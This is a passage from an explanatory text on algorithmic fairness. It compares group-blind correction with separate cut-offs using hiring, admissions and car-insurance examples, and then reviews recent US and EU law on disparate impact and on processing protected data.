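That is a large gap, given how little the other inputs revealed about gender. A second model, trained to predict gender from them, could pick out the woman from a random pair of one woman and one man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the formula above, such a weak link should have passed on only part of the bias. The cut-off may have magnified it, because a small change in the predictions can move many borderline applicants across the line. The model might also have favoured men when trained on the original labels. Lipton and colleagues don't report results for those labels, so the experiment shows that a model without gender can produce a large gap, but not how much of this gap came from the bias they added.

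They then tested a popular compromise, which they call a disparate learning process. The developer uses the protected attribute during training to bring the groups' approval rates closer together, but the finished classifier never reads the attribute and therefore satisfies non-interference by construction.

Their invented hiring example shows how such a classifier gets its result. An employer had hired on work experience alone, and women averaged about 5 years of it, compared with 11 for men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. After the correction, women were hired at 105% of the men's rate because the classifier had started to reward long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old practice would have hired, and accepted long-haired men whom the old practice would have rejected.

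The same thing happened with the university records, where the correction turned 43 students from "admit" to "refuse", including five women whose other features resembled the men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that the correction rewards applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. The correction therefore leaves women who choose male-dominated subfields worse off, which could entrench the imbalance it was meant to reduce.

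The alternative is to read gender openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that this is the most accurate way to reach any chosen pair of admission rates. If a university wants to admit 30% of the women and 30% of the men, it makes the fewest mistakes by taking the 30% of each group with the highest predictions. A classifier that can't read gender either picks those same people or passes over someone for a weaker candidate of the same gender. With the university data, the correction could raise women's rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

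They repeated the comparison on five public datasets. Each percentage below is one group's rate of positive predictions, or of positive labels, divided by the other group's. None of the models uses the protected attribute, but the separate cut-offs in the last column do.

| Data | Attribute | Labels | Ordinary model | Corrected model | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | gender | 36% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
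| Bank marketing | marital status | 72% | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | gender | 86% | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving | marital status | 65% | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving | marital status | 60% | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Models without the attribute widened the gap in the labels on two datasets, narrowed it on two and left it unchanged on one. Deleting the attribute evidently has no reliable effect on group rates. The last column makes the credit card result look better than it is, because Lipton and colleagues matched the accuracy of the corrected model, which was only 74%. Predicting that nobody defaults would have been more than 77% accurate.

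The theorem also measures accuracy against the labels, which may be biased. In the university experiment, this bias does little harm to the ranking among women, because every admitted woman had the same chance of losing her place. If reviewers had been harsher on mothers than on other women, separate cut-offs would have kept that bias.

### Car insurance

In the hiring and university examples, the case for reading the attribute rests on group rates. Teuber and Beckert give an example in which reading it also makes decisions counterfactually fair. It adapts one by Kusner and colleagues about red cars. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggressiveness. The causal model is:

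```
engine   := 3 * gender + 8 * aggressive
accident := 20 * aggressive
```

Gender is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and aggressiveness is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The insurer wants to raise the premium when the accident score is above 12, which happens when aggressiveness is above 0.6. Gender affects the choice of car but not accidents.

The insurer can use either of the two linear classifiers described earlier:

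```
engine only:        raise if 188 * engine >= 1049
engine and gender:  raise if 248 * engine - 749 * gender >= 1121
```

Consider a driver with an aggressiveness of 0.5, who should not pay more.

1. With gender 0, the driver's engine power is 8 × 0.5 = 4. With gender 1, it is 3 + 4 = 7.
2. The first classifier computes 188 × 4 = 752 or 188 × 7 = 1316. Only the second number reaches 1049, so the premium depends on gender.
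3. The second classifier computes 248 × 4 = 992 or 248 × 7 − 749 = 987. Neither reaches 1121, so the premium stays the same.

The second classifier works because its gender term nearly cancels the effect of gender on engine power. Being gender 1 adds 3 to engine power, which adds 248 × 3 = 744 points, and the gender term subtracts 749. The table shows the results of both classifiers for the whole population in the model.

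| | Engine only | Engine and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness at which gender 0 pays more | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Aggressiveness at which gender 1 pays more | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Share of gender 0 paying more | 30% | 43% |
| Share of gender 1 paying more | 68% | 43% |
| Drivers charged wrongly, either way | 19% | 3% |
| Non-interference | holds | fails |
| Fairness spread | 0.36 | 0 |

The spreads come from Teuber and Beckert. The first would be 3/8, or 0.375, if aggressiveness varied continuously, and rounding in their program probably explains the difference. The cancellation in the second classifier is 5 points short of exact, which would affect one driver in 400, but their program counts in hundredths and no hundredth falls in that narrow range.

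Withholding gender therefore makes the classifier charge people for their gender. Including gender as an input prevents this and makes the classifier much more accurate. The shares in the last column are equal because the model gives both genders the same range of aggressiveness. Equal shares wouldn't be a sensible target if the genders differed in risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports an analysis by Baumann and Loi, which concludes that demographic parity is not an appropriate standard for insurance premiums.

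### The reply that correction is unequal treatment

Two drivers each own a car with engine power 6. Under the second classifier, the driver of gender 0 pays more than the driver of gender 1. The insurer can explain that, in its model, the first driver has an aggressiveness of 0.75 and the second 0.375. The first driver can answer that she bought the car to tow a caravan, and that the insurer has judged her by what people of her gender usually drive. On the security view, her complaint succeeds regardless of what the model implies.

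The correction also depends on the accuracy of the number 3 in the first equation. If gender actually adds a different amount, k, to engine power, the spread of the engine-only classifier is k/8, and the spread of the other is |749 − 248k|/1984.

| True effect of gender on engine power | Spread, engine only | Spread, engine and gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.003 |

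If the insurer has overestimated the effect by a factor of two, the two classifiers are about equally unfair. If there is no effect, the correction causes all the unfairness. The insurer can test its model against accident records, because the equations imply that drivers of gender 1 should have fewer accidents than drivers of gender 0 with the same engine. A university whose only labels are its reviewers' past decisions has no such test, because the bias it wants to correct is in the labels.

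The correction is therefore easier to defend when the outcome, such as a crash, is reliably recorded and does not depend on the decision-maker's opinion. Deleting the protected attribute requires no causal model, which is an advantage when nobody can agree on one.

### American law

In the United States, disparate treatment remains unlawful in lending, housing and employment. It includes the deliberate use of a proxy, such as the literacy tests officials once set for voters. But since 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact law, which covers neutral rules with unequal effects.

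Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, quotes the order's principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the position on disparate-impact liability now differs from one area to another.

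Credit law has changed the most. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, gives the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Previously, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has covered neutral criteria only when someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

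The rule also restricts one way of using the attribute to help people. For-profit lenders could previously run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but they may no longer select the participants by race, colour, national origin or sex.

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued to overturn the rule before it took effect. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A borrower can still claim disparate impact under the Act, but would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of it.

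Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that this Act does allow disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department, HUD, amended its disparate-impact regulations in 2020 to follow that decision, and in January 2026 it proposed to remove them and leave the matter to the courts. Removing them would not undo the Supreme Court's ruling.

In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions for programmes that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Education Department did the same in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar final rule from the health department.

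Congress wrote the rules for proving disparate-impact claims in employment into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so agencies can't remove them, but they can withdraw their advice on how to comply. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has submitted a proposal for White House review that would rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines.

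State law may go further than federal law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break the state's fair-lending law. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. A lender that operates nationally therefore can't assume that disparate impact no longer matters.

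### European law

European Union law makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's equality directives prohibit both in the areas they cover, including employment.

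The EU's Court of Justice settled the car-insurance question for insurers in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. For new contracts from 21 December 2012, an insurer may not charge men and women different premiums because of their sex. An insurer therefore could not use the classifier that reads gender, even if the causal model were exactly right. Under the European Commission's guidance on the ruling, insurers may still take engine size into account, even if men drive more powerful cars on average, provided that it is a risk factor in its own right. In Teuber and Beckert's model it isn't one, because a powerful engine is only a sign of an aggressive driver.

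Developers need data on the groups concerned to find or correct bias, but EU data protection law generally restricts the use of "special categories" of data such as race, religion and health, which do not include sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened that exception, which had covered only providers (the firms that develop AI systems) of high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. The new Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers firms that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. It has applied since the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

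Article 4a permits the processing only if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The firm must record why it needed the data, may not pass them to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions suit an audit or a retraining much better than a classifier that uses each applicant's race as an input, which would need the data for as long as it ran. A lender could rely on the article to measure a gap or to train a group-blind correction, but the article doesn't settle whether the resulting decisions are lawful.

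In May 2026, however, the CFPB reduced the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, dropping prices, reasons for refusal and the detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Outsiders will find it harder to measure gaps in that market.

### What a proof could settle in a legal dispute

A non-interference proof bears on claims of disparate treatment and direct discrimination. If an applicant claims that a lender's program marked her down for being a woman, the lender can offer a proof that changing only the recorded sex never changes the decision. The proof is relevant only if it covers the version of the program that the lender ran. If the proof fails because two applications that differ only in recorded sex get different decisions, the applicant can use that pair as evidence.

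The proof can't establish why the lender chose its inputs. Under the CFPB's new wording, a claim about a neutral criterion depends on intent, and the evidence for that is in emails, design documents and testimony. Group-blind correction could be challenged on this ground. The developer uses race in training to move approvals from one group to another, so an opponent might argue that the resulting weights are proxies designed to advantage one group, even though the finished classifier passes every information-flow check.

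Where disparate impact or indirect discrimination is still the legal test, the court needs the approval rates, the lender's reasons and the available alternatives, and a proof of non-interference supplies none of these. Such a proof could still help the court assess an alternative. If an expert proposes a model with a smaller gap in approval rates and proves that it satisfies non-interference, the lender can't reject that model on the ground that the model's decisions depend directly on race or sex.
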